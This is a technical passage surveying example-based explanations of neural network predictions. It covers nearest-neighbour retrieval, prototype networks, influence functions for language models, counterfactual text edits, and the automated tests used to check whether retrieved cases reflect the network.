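In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) used the representations of BERT and a similar network, RoBERTa, to find the training examples nearest to an input. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The neighbours helped them find mislabelled examples and misleading associations the networks had learned. When a network had low confidence, they based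 the prediction on the neighbours instead. They describe the neighbours as the training examples responsible for a prediction, but closeness alone cannot establish this.

A twin system would also use the classifier's output weights. Keane and colleagues list factual twin systems only for tables and images, but the output-layer version of COLE needs no change for BERT. For BERT-base, the program computes contributions from the 768 numbers in the marker's vector. Some BERT classifiers have another layer between that vector and the output, and the program then has to use that layer's activations instead. In the film reviews, a feature that responds to musicals would move C further from the query. If that feature has little weight towards "positive", multiplying by the weight removes most of the difference.

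*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* applies a similar idea to individual words. The 2022 paper represents texts by the saliency scores of their words and uses these representations to investigate the errors of a toxic-comment classifier. The classifier labelled one comment toxic even though it contained little more than "fine with me". For each such error, the researchers retrieved the five nearest training comments whose label matched the prediction. They inspected the results by hand and found better neighbours when they kept only the five highest-scoring words than when they kept the whole vocabulary. This method suits a search for trigger words, but it could not match the query to C because they share no words.

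Developers can also use a general embedding model, a separate network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. This is convenient because it requires no access to the classifier. However, the neighbours only show which texts the embedding model places close together, and the classifier doesn't affect the search unless the developer filters the results by its predictions. For a given review, the model would return the same neighbours whether the classifier sorts reviews by sentiment or by genre, and even if the sentiment classifier had learned to count exclamation marks.

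A retriever can have this problem even when it uses the same kind of network as the classifier. *Cross-Domain Generalization Through Memorization* (2020) describes two ways to detect duplicate questions. One adds an output layer to BERT and trains it further on the task. The other uses BERT's vectors from before that training to find the nearest labelled pairs of questions, then takes a vote weighted by closeness. The neighbours fully account for the result of the vote but not for the trained classifier's prediction, because the further training changed the vectors.

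Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how much the choice of attribution method matters for models that generate text. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets each and ranked 1,000 training texts per model and dataset with 12 methods. The methods used loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or word overlap. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible.

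Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores for two texts could predict which text another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that used the same kind of information. BM25 often matched texts because they contained the same instruction template. Other methods grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, which have no topic in common but play a similar role in a conversation. Schoenegger and Roth caution that classifiers may behave differently. The low agreement shows that a developer can't assume a method that uses little compute will return the same texts as one that uses more, though it doesn't show which method is right.

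### Turning prototypes into readable text

A prototype network for text learns vectors, which a viewer can't read. Li and colleagues used a decoder to turn such vectors into pictures, but a decoder for text may produce a meaningless string of words. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, avoid this by replacing each prototype with the vector of a real training text, much as ProtoPNet does with image patches. Their network, ProSeNet, works as follows:

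1. A recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, turns it into a single vector e.
2. For each prototype p, the network computes the similarity exp(−‖e − p‖²). This is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones.
3. It multiplies the similarities by weights that can't be negative and adds them up to get a score for each class.
4. After every four passes through the training data, it replaces each prototype with the nearest vector of a training text.

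ProSeNet classified the query "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative. The most similar prototype, "good food but worst service", had a similarity of 0.69 and a weight of 2.1 towards "negative", so it contributed 1.45. The next, "service is really slow", had a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1, so it contributed 0.33. The first prototype, which praises the food and then criticises the service as the query does, therefore supplied about four-fifths of their combined contribution. Because ProSeNet's weights can't be negative, the viewer doesn't need to consider prototypes that count against a class. Negative weights made Li and colleagues' digit prototypes misleading.

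Training often produces near-duplicates if there are more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes, so Ming and colleagues add a penalty for prototypes that are too close together. They also shorten the prototypes by leaving out words. A 20-word sentence has about a million possible shortened versions, so the program explores only the most promising ones. The network then encodes the shortened text and uses its vector as the prototype, so the viewer reads the same text that the network compares with the query. If leaving out "not" moves the vector far from the original prototype, the search will tend to reject that version.

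In *ProtoTEx*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) combine prototypes with BART, a pretrained language model, to detect propaganda in news sentences. They leave the prototypes as learned vectors and show the training sentences nearest to the prototypes that most influenced the prediction. They call these explanations faithful by design. The prediction depends entirely on the distances to the prototypes, but the displayed sentences are only near the prototypes. A viewer has to guess what the sentences have in common, and the guess may not match what the prototype responds to.

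A further difficulty in propaganda detection is that ordinary sentences have little in common except the absence of propaganda. ProtoTEx gives them a single "negative" prototype, alongside 19 for propaganda, and trains the two groups in alternation. Das and colleagues tested it on 21,230 sentences, 35.2% of which contained propaganda. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. Averaged over the two classes, ProtoTEx scored 0.75, the same as BART without prototypes, and a vote of nearest neighbours scored 0.67. A simpler version scored 0.62, but it lacked both the negative prototype and the alternating training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prototype. Even with the negative prototype, ProtoTEx explains a negative prediction with ordinary news sentences, which can hardly show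 a viewer what the query lacks.

*Learning to Explain* (2025) trains a separate prototype model to explain how a large language model classifies texts. It clusters the vectors of all training sentences, uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype and displays the training sentence nearest to it. The model compares every sentence of a query with the prototypes and adds up the results, so a viewer can see how much each sentence contributed. However, if the film review were two sentences, "The plot is thin" and "Lund's performance saves it", the sum could reflect a complaint and some praise but not that the second sentence qualifies the first. As with any separate model, the developer also has to check that the prototype model's prediction for the query matches the language model's.

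*Prototype Language Models* (2026) puts prototypes inside a model that generates text. A developer can look at the training passages that most activate each prototype and the tokens it makes more probable, then switch it off to see what changes. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a name and a short description for each prototype. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace a language model's attention layers with prototypes and report that the prototypes come to represent concepts with obvious names, such as "woman". A named concept becomes a case only when someone retrieves training passages that activate it, because the name alone gives the viewer no concrete example.

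### Influence on a language model's output

A classifier outputs one label, but a generative language model produces text token by token, so the developer has to decide whether to explain one token, a sentence or the whole answer. The loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so an influence method can explain any part of the answer by summing the losses on only the tokens in that part.

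Suppose a model answers a question with "Well, the capital is Paris", after giving "Well" a probability of 0.05 and "Paris" 0.95. At the output layer, the error on a chosen token is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.95 for "Well" and 0.05 for "Paris". The gradient for the whole answer may therefore reflect the chatty opening more than the fact, and the most influential texts may be chatty replies about other subjects. Someone who wants to know where the model learned the capital should explain only the token "Paris".

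Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also use a contrast in *Under the Influence*. They compute a training text's influence on a true sentence, such as one that places Paris in France, and subtract the text's influence on a false version that places Paris in Germany. Any influence that is equal for both sentences cancels out. But someone has to know the right answer and write a suitable false one.

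The influence function needs a gradient for every training text and the inverse of the Hessian, which is impractical at the scale of a language model. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations, all of which start by compressing the gradients:

- **GradSim** leaves out the Hessian and compares the compressed gradients directly.
- **TrackStar** replaces the Hessian with a table of how the numbers in the compressed gradients vary together.
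- **K-FAC** replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the exact table has about 348 billion entries, while K-FAC's two tables have about 1.2 million in total. Even with these reductions, the researchers scored samples of about 5 million sentences instead of the whole training data. A program could also narrow down the texts with a fast method before running a slow one. Schoenegger and Roth advise using the same kind of method for both steps, since a different kind may discard texts that the slow method would have ranked highly.

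To test whether influential texts have the expected content, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style language models, once on all the data and once without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They examined only queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each query, they counted how many of the ten most influential texts, ranked by the contrast, came from the removed group.

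Up to 86% did for sentences such as "There are few cars", compared with at most 51% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for words such as "himself". BM25 found the "himself" sentences every time, probably because the true and false versions of those queries differ in exactly that word. For facts, the best figures were 35% for models trained on a broad collection of texts and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia.

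Many of the other texts were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for the facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten texts mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the total, overlapping with the other categories. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the step that divides each gradient by its length. This step is meant to stop outliers from dominating, but it also gives a single name in a very short text more weight.

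The results for facts come from a small selection of queries, since only 52 facts from the broad collection and 261 from Wikipedia met the test's conditions. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on well-covered facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The models were also small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

However, studies of larger models have reached similar conclusions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, which tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found texts that supported a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also cite Chang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact. A text can make an answer more probable without stating it, so users should not treat a list of influential texts as a list of citations.

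Checking such a list by retraining takes too much computation for a service to do it for every answer. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, this check alone took about 5,700 GPU hours.

### Influential texts, matching texts and supplied passages

A user who sees a text next to a model's answer may assume that the answer came from it. Systems show such texts for at least three different reasons:

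| | How a program finds the text | What the user learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training text | Estimates how training on it affected the output | Training on this text probably made the output more likely | Whether the text states the answer |
| Word-for-word match | Searches the training data for strings from the output | The same words occur in the training data | Whether the model learned them from this text |
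| Supplied passage | A search program adds it to the model's input before the model answers | The passage was available to the model | Whether the answer depends on it |

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's AI assistant how long to keep a wound dry, and it answers "Keep the wound dry for 48 hours". The system had added the clinic's leaflet to the model's input. An exact-match search such as OLMoTrace's might find the sentence in 300 training texts, including one from a forum for dog owners. An influence method might rank short fragments containing "48 hours" highest. Only the leaflet gives the patient a good reason to trust the answer, but the leaflet may not be what caused the model to give that answer.

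The clinic can test this by changing "48 hours" in the leaflet to "72 hours" and asking again. If the answer changes to 72, it depends on the leaflet. If it stays at 48, the model is probably using what it learned in training. Deleting the leaflet is a weaker test, because a model that had used the leaflet may still give the same answer from training.

One text can belong in more than one row of the table. If the clinic published its leaflet online years ago, the leaflet may also be in the training data. A display should therefore state how the system found each text, because a label such as "source" would fit all three rows and wouldn't distinguish them.

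### Highlighting, excerpting and summarising

Highlighting leaves the text complete and shows the reader where to look. The easiest method marks the words that the query and the case share, but for the query and case A, it would mark the film's title and the actor's name. Saliency scores are a better guide because they come from the network, but they usually apply to single words, and the pattern in the query depends on a combination of words. Marking "thin" and "saves" shows a complaint and some praise, but not that the praise outweighs the complaint. A program could instead link "thin" to "forgettable" and "saves" to "rescues", as Kenny and colleagues link regions of images. With any of these methods, readers in a hurry will skip the unmarked text.

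Excerpting saves more time but can reverse the meaning. For example, "The plot of Harbour Lights is thin" could come from a favourable review but sounds negative on its own. A developer can run the network on the excerpt alone and reject the excerpt if the prediction changes. ProSeNet's shortened prototypes don't have this problem, because the network uses the shortened versions to make predictions, not just for display.

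A summary can be shorter still, but a language model has to write it, and its wording may not appear in the case. For case C, "positive review of a musical" would leave out the pattern that made C a good match. "Weak material saved by good acting" would include it, but the language model would probably write that even if the sentiment network had matched the texts for another reason. The viewer would then get a convincing explanation that came from the summariser. *Prototype Language Models* deals with a similar risk by treating its machine-written descriptions as a convenience for browsing the prototypes. In a display for users, each summary should at least link to the full text.

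### Counterfactual edits

Case A is almost an ideal counterfactual for the query because only two words differ: "and" replaces "but", and "sinks" replaces "saves". Real collections of texts, like those of photographs, rarely contain such a pair, so most methods edit the query instead.

Editing text is harder than editing an image, because words can't change by small amounts. A gradient can indicate how to shift the vector for "saves" to lower the positive score, but there may be no word at the shifted position. The edited sentence also has to be fluent. Replacing only "saves" with "sinks" gives "The plot is thin, but her performance sinks it", where "but" no longer makes sense. Changing both words gives a natural sentence but requires a larger edit, so a method has to balance fluency against edit size.

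Texts have adversarial examples too. If replacing "saves" with "salvages" in a positive review makes the network predict "negative", the developer has found a weakness in the network, but a user learns nothing about what would have made the review negative.

MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters published in 2021, searches for small, fluent edits to a text that change a classifier's prediction. It first trains a language model to fill gaps in texts so that they fit a given label. To explain a prediction, it then removes the words to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, uses the language model to fill the gaps to fit a different label, and keeps the versions that change the prediction. It varies how many words it removes to find a small edit that works.

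Polyjuice, which Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues published in the same year, generates edits without using the classifier, so the developer then has to run the classifier on each edit to find those that change the prediction. A user can specify the type of change, such as adding a negation or replacing a word, and where to make it.

A developer can now ask a general language model to make the review negative while changing as few words as possible. The result is usually fluent, but the model may rewrite more than necessary. To find which changes matter, the developer can restore the original words one at a time and run the classifier after each step.

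A harder problem is that the language model chooses edits that would make the review negative to a human reader. Suppose the sentiment network predicted "positive" mainly because of Vera Lund's name, since most reviews of her films in the training data are favourable. The language model would probably replace "saves" and leave the name alone. MiCE would be more likely to replace the name, because it chooses words by their effect on the classifier. A developer who uses a general language model should therefore also ask for versions that change names and other details that ought not to affect the prediction.

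## Tests of whether retrieved cases reflect the network

A retriever always returns cases, and a viewer can usually find some resemblance between them and the query. Researchers have therefore devised automated tests that need no human judgment. Some check whether the retrieved cases depend on the network at all, and others check whether they support its prediction.

### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues designed their three tests as minimum requirements for a relevance metric, so a metric that passes all three may still be poor.

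The model randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced for saliency maps in 2018, checks whether a metric depends on the network. It ranks all the training examples for a query twice, once with the trained network and once with a network of the same design but random weights. The two networks compute very different things, so if the metric depends on the network, the two rankings should be unrelated and their rank correlation should be about 0. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1.

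The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the label that the network predicted for the query. A user who is shown a dog to explain the prediction "cat" may conclude that the network is wrong even when it is right.

The identical subclass test is stricter. The researchers randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two groups and trained a network to tell only the groups apart. If cats and frogs are in the same group, they share a label, but a frog is still a strange example for explaining a cat. The test therefore requires the top-ranked example to come from the query's original class. It uses only queries that the network classified correctly.

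Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables, using linear classifiers as well as networks. They repeated each test ten times with 500 queries. The averages for seven of their 14 metrics were:

| Metric | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
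| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Distances between raw inputs fail the first test by definition, because they don't depend on the network and so give the same ranking whether or not it is trained. The all-layer cosine failed because its correlation was close to 0.8 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on Segment, a table with 19 columns. The last layer passed, but its correlation on Segment was still about 0.6, so an untrained network would produce a fairly similar ranking. This is probably because random weights roughly preserve the distances between inputs, as do the random projections used to compress gradients. A developer building a twin system for a small table would do better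 to run this test on that table than to rely on the average.

The randomisation test is easy to pass. A program that shuffled the training examples, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass because different weights would produce a different shuffle.

### Results for images, texts and tables

The scores behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. This table covers only the networks, and each cell gives the identical class score followed by the identical subclass score. TREC contains questions sorted by type of answer, AGNews contains news items, and Vehicle is a table with 18 columns.

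| Data | Network | Cosine, raw inputs | Cosine, last layer | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images) | Small convolutional | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | Small convolutional | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.99 / 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | MobileNetV2 | 0.30 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.32 | – | 0.99 / 0.54 |
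| TREC (texts) | Recurrent | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.81 |
| AGNews (texts) | Recurrent | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.65 |
| Vehicle (table) | Three-layer | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 1.00 / 0.82 |
| Segment (table) | Three-layer | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.97 / 0.81 |

If the classes were equal in size, a random choice would pass the identical class test 10% of the time on the image datasets and 25% on AGNews and Vehicle. For most of these networks, the influence function was therefore no better than chance at finding a case with the predicted label. Its overall average of 0.372 is higher because it did better on the linear classifiers.

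For photographs, the results depended heavily on how good the network was. The small network got 72% of CIFAR-10 images right, and a search over its last layer found a case with the predicted label 78% of the time. MobileNetV2 got 89% right, and the same search always found one. If the network is good, a plain search over its last layer may be enough to pass this test, and it needs far less storage than gradients.

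One of the news examples shows how the metrics differ. The query was a headline about a poll in which John Kerry had widened his lead in California, and the network predicted "World". The gradient cosine returned a headline about another poll of the same election. The last layer returned a report of a hurricane approaching Florida, labelled "Sci/Tech", and the influence function returned one about the death of a Greek judo competitor, labelled "Sports". But the cosine between raw inputs, which does not use the network, found the same poll as the gradient cosine.

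On the subclass test, gradient cosine scored lower than the raw inputs on Segment, and lower than the all-layer cosine on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2 (0.54 against 0.71). Its lead in the published subclass averages comes from linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers and so count towards its average but not towards the averages for layers. Over the seven networks alone, gradient cosine averages about 0.72 and the all-layer cosine about 0.74. Gradient cosine is still the better choice overall because it passed the randomisation test on every dataset.

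The last layer and the raw inputs both score about 0.64 on the subclass test over the same seven networks. The last layer's result may still be faithful to the network, because a network that learned only to separate two groups need not keep cats and frogs apart in its last layer. If it computes nearly the same representation for both, a frog is an accurate case for a cat, but the test counts it as wrong. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the networks' representations to check that they distinguish the original classes. The plots showed fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and AGNews, the datasets with the lowest subclass scores.

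Most displays show more than one case, so the researchers also counted how often all of the top ten matched the query, first by predicted label and then by original class. For the small CIFAR-10 network, all ten had the predicted label 92% of the time with gradient cosine and 33% with the last layer. With gradient cosine, all ten came from the query's original class 1% of the time, so a user who looks at ten cases from such a network will nearly always find at least one that seems out of place.

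### Cases that always agree with the prediction

A near-perfect score on the identical class test is weak evidence that the retrieved cases reflect the network, because a retriever that picked a random training example with the predicted label would score 1.000. Gradient cosine scores close to this because its formula compares the errors on the two examples, and those errors depend on the labels.

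Gradient cosine scored 1.00 for one of the linear classifiers, which got only 35% of CIFAR-10 images right. So for nearly two-thirds of the images, the metric returned a case whose label matched the classifier's wrong prediction. Hanawa and colleagues justify requiring this match with research showing that people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That is a good reason to avoid nonsensical explanations of correct predictions. But when the prediction is wrong, a case with a different label could alert the user to the error, and the requirement rules such cases out.

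Suppose a network gives a photograph a 51% probability of being a leopard and 49% of being a cheetah, and its ten nearest training images are five leopards and five cheetahs. A retriever that must match the prediction will show only leopards, and the user will see no sign that the network was uncertain. The hidden disagreement can be a sign of error. In the Memory Wrap results described earlier, the network was right much less often when its highest-weighted image had a different predicted class from the query. A display can show cases with the predicted label and also state how many of the nearest neighbours had a different one.

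### Large gradients and class outliers

The influence function and the gradient dot product did badly mainly because they give higher scores to training examples with long gradients. Under the dot product, a training example whose gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's scores lower than one with a cosine of only 0.1 if the second gradient is more than ten times as long.

Such differences in length are common. In a linear classifier, the length of an example's gradient is the length of its error vector times the length of its input. Suppose a three-class model is trained on two examples with inputs of equal length, both labelled as the first class. If it gives one example probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the error vector is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), whose length is about 0.024. If it gives the other (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), the error vector is (−0.98, 0.97, 0.01), whose length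 is about 1.38. The second gradient is 56 times as long, so it needs a cosine of only about 0.018 to rank above the first, even if the first has a cosine of 1. Examples that the network gets badly wrong, including many mislabelled ones, are therefore retrieved ahead of those it has learned well.

Hanawa and colleagues tried to fix these metrics by replacing the dot product with a cosine. For the influence function, this raised the identical class score from 0.09 to 0.82 on MNIST and from 0.29 to 0.99 on TREC. On CIFAR-10 the score rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, which means that gradient length cannot be the whole problem there. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the change raised the score of the Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, from 0.20 to 0.93. This suggests that the remaining problem lies in either the Hessian or how the program computed it.

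Other methods also return outliers repeatedly. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) defines class outliers as training examples with a high loss, which partly look like members of another class. The paper found every method it examined susceptible to them, and shows the two training images that each of four methods returned most often for an image classifier. In *AIDE* (2024), the same group proposed a method intended to resist outliers. They observe that the problem did not appear in one example because the prediction was clearly correct. If this holds more widely, outliers will tend to appear when the prediction is not clearly correct, which is when a user most needs a good explanation.

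Nematov and colleagues report that attempts to suppress outliers can make explanations less correct. This makes sense because a mislabelled image may have changed the prediction, in which case an explanation that leaves it out is inaccurate.

A developer can check in a few minutes whether the same few training examples are retrieved for many different queries, by retrieving the top case for 500 varied queries and counting how often each example appears. If a handful of examples account for most of the results, retrieval depends more on properties of those examples than on the queries. Low counts do not show that the cases are good, since choosing cases at random would also spread the results evenly across the training set.

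### Agreement between a twin system and its network

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* measures agreement, which is how often a vote among the nearest cases matches the network's prediction, correct or not. Kenny and Keane chose datasets on which an unweighted nearest-neighbour vote was clearly less accurate than the network, so that the choice of weights would matter. They also removed the training examples that the network misclassified.

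Their networks for tabular data had one hidden layer. For images, they used networks with three convolutional layers, as well as features from InceptionResNetV2, a 572-layer network trained on ImageNet. The retriever searched a layer of learned features, and the unweighted version used the activations of those features. In the table, "best global" is the highest score among methods that use one set of weights for all queries, "local linear" is Nugent and Cunningham's method, and COLE uses DeepLIFT.

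| Data | No weights | Best global | Local linear | COLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 (table) | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid disease (table) | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Nursery applications (table) | 0.790 | 0.966 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Adult Census (table) | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Credit default (table) | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bank marketing (table) | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
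| Breast cancer (table) | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| MNIST (images) | 0.996 | – | – | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 0.952 | – | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 128 features (images) | 0.811 | – | – | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features (images) | 0.783 | – | – | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, InceptionResNetV2 (images) | 0.705 | – | – | 0.984 |

COLE was best or tied for best on every dataset. For images, it raised the mean from 0.849 to 0.996, and the gain was largest for the most complex network. The image experiment compared COLE only with the unweighted search, so it shows that contributions are better than activations by this measure, but not that they are better than gradient cosine or any other metric.

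On tabular data, COLE's advantage depended on the number of classes. On Connect-4, thyroid disease and nursery applications, which have more than two classes, COLE agreed with the network on every test row. On the other four datasets, which have two classes, its advantage over the best global weights was between 0 and 0.036. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in a multi-class output layer help to separate the classes.

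Those weights can also reveal the prediction. For a multi-class network, COLE computes each example's contributions to the class that the network predicted for it. Suppose a feature has a positive weight towards "cat" and a negative one towards "dog", and its activation can't be negative. Its contribution is then never negative in images the network labels "cat" and never positive in those it labels "dog", so a search that compares contributions can separate the two groups by sign alone. The networks in these tests had further layers between the features and the output, so the pattern may have been less strict, but it would help to explain the near-perfect scores. A two-class network with one output has only one set of output weights, so they can't reveal the prediction in this way.

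Neither experiment used texts. Keane and colleagues later wrote that contributions had consistently found good factual cases for a variety of networks. *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), a doctoral thesis, claims that twin systems have the highest fidelity of the methods it compares. Both assessments come from the university where the method originated. Anyone who builds a twin system for a BERT classifier should measure agreement on their own texts, using both activations and contributions.

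### The same prediction for different reasons

High agreement does not show that the retriever and the network use the same features. On the Adult Census data, the unweighted search agreed with the network on 98.7% of rows, although the network had supplied no feature weights and had only determined which training examples to leave out. Columns in real tables often vary together, so two systems can rely on different columns and still give the same answers.

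Suppose a bank's network decides on income alone, while the retriever compares only housing. If 95% of applicants are either renters with low incomes or owners with high incomes, the two will agree about 95% of the time. The retriever will then explain a refusal by showing another refused renter, and the applicant may think renting was the problem.

A retriever can get a perfect agreement score of 1.000 even more simply. Once the developer has removed the misclassified training examples, it can pick at random any example whose label matches the network's prediction. Its choice then depends on the query only through the predicted label. A fair comparison of metrics would include this retriever, or would restrict every metric to examples with the predicted label and then test which of those examples each metric selects.

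Changing the query gives stronger evidence. The bank's developer can raise a refused renter's income in steps and record the income at which the network's decision and the retriever's vote each change. If the network accepts the applicant at $55,000 and the retriever's vote never changes, the retriever doesn't reflect the network, however well the two agree on real applicants. The developer should also test unusual combinations, such as renters with high incomes, because systems that decide for different reasons disagree on these cases.

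For images and text, a developer can test a retriever by introducing a known reason for a network's predictions. For example, they can add a small grey square to most training photographs of one bird species, train a network, and confirm that adding the square to other photographs changes the predictions. A good retriever should then explain a changed prediction with training photographs that contain the square. If it returns birds with similar plumage instead, the explanation is plausible but false, and neither the identical class test nor the agreement score would detect the error. A retriever that passes this test may still fail with subtler reasons, such as traces of JPEG compression.

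### Sets of texts for a language model

Tests based on class labels do not work for a model that writes text, because its answers have no class. They also judge each case separately, although a user usually sees several at once, and five nearly identical texts tell the user little more than one. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a score for a whole set of cases. It measures how well the loss gradients of the selected training texts can be combined to reproduce the gradient of the query and its answer:

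score = ‖g‖² / ‖g − (t₁g₁ + t₂g₂ + … + tₖgₖ)‖²

Here g is the query's gradient, g₁ to gₖ are those of the k selected texts, and t₁ to tₖ are weights that the program fits for each query. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a reader can interpret them as shares of importance. The numerator and denominator are averages over the queries. Schoenegger and Roth report the score in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A combination that scores 0 dB does no better than all zeros would.

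To see how this works, take a query gradient of (1, 0) and a set of one text, whose weight must then be 1:

| Selected text | Its gradient | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the query | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 | 17 dB |
| Unrelated, with a short gradient | (0, 0.1) | 1.01 | −0.04 dB |
| Outlier | (5, 20) | 416 | −26 dB |

The score penalises outliers heavily, but an unrelated text with a small gradient gets almost 0 dB because it adds almost nothing to the combination.

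Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on a collection of instructions and answers. They explained 1,000 queries with sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 texts from a sample of 86,600. They ranked the texts with three methods: DataInf, which approximates the influence function; LESS, which compares gradients; and BM25, which compares words. To save computation, DataInf and LESS used only the small group of extra weights trained during fine-tuning.

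The obvious strategy is to show the k top-ranked texts. The researchers compared it with a rule that also rewards coverage, borrowed from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. The coverage of a set is the sum, over all candidate texts, of each candidate's similarity to the closest member of the set. The rule starts from the 100 top-ranked texts and repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

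(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / cost^(1−λ)

where a more influential text has a lower cost. With λ at 0, this selects the top-ranked texts, and with λ at 1, it considers only coverage.

Suppose there are three candidate texts, with costs of 1, 1.1 and 1.5. The first two are near-duplicates, with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The rule starts with the first text. Adding the second would then raise coverage by only 0.1, while adding the third would raise it by 0.9. With λ at 0.25, the second text has a value of 0.95 and the third 0.87, so the rule still picks the near-duplicate. With λ at 0.5, the values are 1.00 and 1.13, so it picks the third.

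In one real example, the five top-ranked texts included several with nearly the same instruction. The rule kept two of these when λ was 0.25 and one when λ was 0.5 or 0.75. AIDE, without the parts that apply only to classifiers, selected the same five texts as the plain ranking.

For sets of ten, the average scores in decibels were:

| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
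| Coverage rule, λ = 0.5 | −20.3 | −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Coverage only, λ = 1 | −19.5 | −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

For both gradient-based methods, the texts ranked most influential reproduced the query's gradient far worse than random texts did. Selecting only texts whose removal should make the answer less likely was hardly better, at −21.5 dB for DataInf and −21.8 dB for LESS. The coverage rule reduced the squared error by roughly 40% to 50% but still did much worse than random choice.

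A score of −22.9 dB means that the combined gradient differs from the query's by about 14 times the length of the query's gradient. Since the weights add up to 1, this is possible only if the selected texts have very long gradients, as outliers do. The lowest-ranked texts' better score of −0.1 dB is just as easy to explain, since a combination at right angles to the query's gradient and about a sixth as long would get the same score. Schoenegger and Roth argue that the lowest-ranked texts suit an explanation because removing them is least likely to change the answer. But removing an irrelevant text doesn't change the answer either, and irrelevant texts with short gradients would also score just under 0 dB. This result therefore doesn't justify showing users the least influential texts.

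The researchers also checked the score against a second measure. They trained each model for one step on a selected set and, separately, on a random set of the same size, then compared how likely the original answer became. The correlation between this measure and the score was only 0.09 over all sets, but 0.58 among sets scoring above 0 dB. On average, low-scoring sets made the answer about as likely as random sets did. The top-ranked texts were therefore much worse than random by the score, but about equal to random by the second measure. Neither result supports showing them, but the 20 dB gap exaggerates how much worse they are.

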